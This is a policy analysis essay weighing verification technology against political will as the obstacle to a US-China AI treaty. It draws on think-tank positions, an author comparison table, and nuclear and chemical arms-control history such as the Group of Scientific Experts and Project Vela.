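Other authors blame the rivalry itself. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a geopolitical deadlock in which the United States has no incentive to limit its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also cites China's refusal to accept verification provisions. If that refusal is the obstacle, new technology would help only if it changed what China is willing to let others see. Goldstein and Salib also put incentives first, since they want the United States to threaten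 China's AI industry to make a deal attractive. Wagman would limit the deal to emergencies that both sides fear.

The two governments may also fear different things. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* cites Kyle Chan, who says Chinese developers have too little computing power to expect AI that rapidly improves itself any time soon, so their government feels less urgency about losing control of such systems. If Chan is right, American chip controls may be reducing China's interest in the kind of agreement American researchers most want, and better inspections would do little to restore that interest.

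Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as hard as people assume. Grace points out that some of the people who seem trapped in the race say AI is a huge and imminent danger. This is a fair challenge to company leaders who describe the race as beyond their control, but it is less persuasive when applied to governments, since Trump and Xi have not said they want to stop.

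### Both together

Harack and colleagues think verification and political will depend on each other. They forecast that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. Without it, they warn, AI computations will "remain largely unverifiable". Politics also affects which tools are usable, because the military may not allow a method on its sites even if it works technically.

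Harack and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention to show that verification can be a necessary condition for an agreement. States did not agree to the convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Harack and colleagues expect AI, unlike biological weapons, to need similar assurance because a hidden advantage could be very valuable.

Political change also explains some of the progress on chemical weapons. Soviet leaders resisted mandatory short-notice inspections for years, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted them in 1987, even though inspectors' instruments had not suddenly become much better.

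The prediction by Harack and colleagues is also hard to test, because if states still cannot verify each other's AI training in five years, one could always say they did not try hard enough. A fairer test would be to fund a few large trials properly and see whether they work.

The authors on different sides of this debate overlap. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford study, which notes that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. One person can consistently put their name to both works, because Scher's work with Thiergart examines what governments could do if they were already determined, whereas the Oxford study also examines how better tools could make more agreements acceptable to them.

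No one appears to have surveyed experts on how verification ranks against political will, secrecy and enforcement as an obstacle to an AI agreement. The closest surveys cover other topics. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on AI's future, and their top concerns included lost jobs, damage to democracy and the power of AI companies over governments. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a survey in which experts ranked legal and regulatory frameworks second among the hurdles to combating AI threats, but it concerned threats such as hacking rather than treaties. The rankings below are therefore the judgments of individual authors.

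| Author or work | What comes first | Main sense of "obstacle" | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute | Verification | Current block | Assumes that governments want to slow down |
| Amodo | Verification | Necessary condition | Builds the tools it recommends |
| David Sacks | Verification, which he thinks impossible | Current block | The US government may not want a deal anyway |
| IFP | Research on verification | Best use of effort | Governments may never use the results |
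| Scher and Thiergart | Political will | Current block | Will depends on how much access a deal requires |
| *The current bottleneck is political will* | Persuading officials | Current block and best use of effort | Relies on measures that a country can take alone |
| Chatham House | Rivalry | Current block | A crisis could change it quickly |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification and will together | Necessary conditions | Hard to test |
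| Coe and Vaynman | Protecting secrets | Necessary condition | Some checks reveal very little |
| Daley | Rising demands for proof | Current block | Leaders who want a deal can accept doubt |
| Panda and McKeon | Domestic and international politics | Current block | Their evidence comes from nuclear weapons |
| Goldstein and Salib | Giving China a reason to sign | Current block | Threats may harden China's position |
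| Iklé | Response to violations | Necessary condition | Some violators do give way to patient pressure |

### Does verification create political will?

Governments may be more willing to sign an agreement if verification works, because they have less to fear from signing. Harack and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both expect this, but they cite the same historical study, by Toivanen, so they don't provide two independent pieces of evidence. The Oxford study's example is the INF Treaty, where Gorbachev's wish for a deal may have mattered more than the new checks.

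The history of the Group of Scientific Experts tests the idea over a longer period. An international disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in 1976 after Sweden proposed it. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War designed a worldwide system for sharing data that can reveal underground nuclear explosions. They held large trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial, begun in 1995, became the basis for the test-ban treaty's monitoring network.

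For most of that time their work produced no treaty. Talks among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete test ban ended without agreement in 1980, and the Reagan administration chose not to resume them. Negotiations on the present treaty began only in 1994, after the Cold War ended and Moscow and Washington stopped testing. Progress in seismology was not the main cause of either change.

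Once governments wanted a treaty, however, they finished the text in less than three years. The scientists had already tested much of the monitoring system, and experts from rival countries knew how to work together. Without that preparation, the talks would probably have taken longer, and governments might have lost interest before finishing. The case suggests that verification research does little to make governments want a treaty but can help them complete one once they do.

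Project Vela, which IFP recommends as a model for AI, is an example of political will leading to investment in verification. In 1959, when the Eisenhower administration was already negotiating a nuclear test ban, the US Defense Department's research agency began this programme to detect nuclear tests. Vela funded a great deal of seismology, as well as satellites that could detect explosions in space. The first satellites went into orbit in October 1963, about a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. To start the research, Eisenhower needed only enough political support to fund it, not enough to get a treaty through the Senate.

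A government can pay for verification long before it is ready to accept limits on AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends this even to a US government that is building advanced AI as fast as it can. The project would fund ways to check compliance so that the government could later switch to an international agreement to delay development.

### Funding verification before a deal

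IFP made the fullest case for early funding in August 2026. By what it calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. The advanced AI servers they need can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. Most of the work is too far from a commercial product for companies to pay for it.

IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to build shared test sites and, eventually, a fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and runs real AI work on it. The teams would make mock agreements with each other and win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would be especially useful because it could show how often the tools detect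 cheating, which the current pilots have not yet shown.

Better verification tools could also change what kind of agreement is possible. IFP warns that without them, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments could verify only crude measures such as closing data centres. With better tools, governments could limit the most dangerous research and leave other uses of AI alone. IFP adds that companies could use the same tools for smaller purposes, such as showing one another that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data, so money spent on the tools would not be wasted even if governments never agreed to slow down.

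The urgency of verification research depends partly on whether political will is likely to arrive suddenly or slowly. Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may emerge only in response to a crisis. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many tools within months, but that more robust versions would take a few years. Suppose an accident makes both governments willing for two years, and a robust system takes three years to build. Engineers who start on the day of the accident would finish a year too late, but starting two years earlier would leave them a year to spare. People who think a lack of will is the current obstacle, but expect will to come suddenly, therefore have a strong reason to fund verification now. If they expect it to grow slowly through persuasion, engineers will have more warning, and the case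 for funding advocacy instead is stronger.

The main danger of putting research first is that it can become an excuse for delay. *The current bottleneck is political will* supports more research on open questions, but argues that further study of risks people already understand well enough to act on "becomes a form of avoidance". A leader who does not want an AI agreement could fund verification research for years and keep calling the technology promising but immature, even if the researchers were sincere. The nuclear powers exploded hundreds of weapons underground while the Group of Scientific Experts was improving its methods for detecting such tests.

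Research does not have to delay talks, though. Inspectors could start counting chips while engineers work on better devices. A government could also say in advance what result would satisfy it, which would make it harder to keep raising the standard. For example, it might promise to open negotiations if a system caught 90% of large hidden runs within two months, in trials where independent experts tried to defeat it. IFP wants its consortium to set goals and dates for the technology, but does not ask the US government to promise anything if the engineers meet them.
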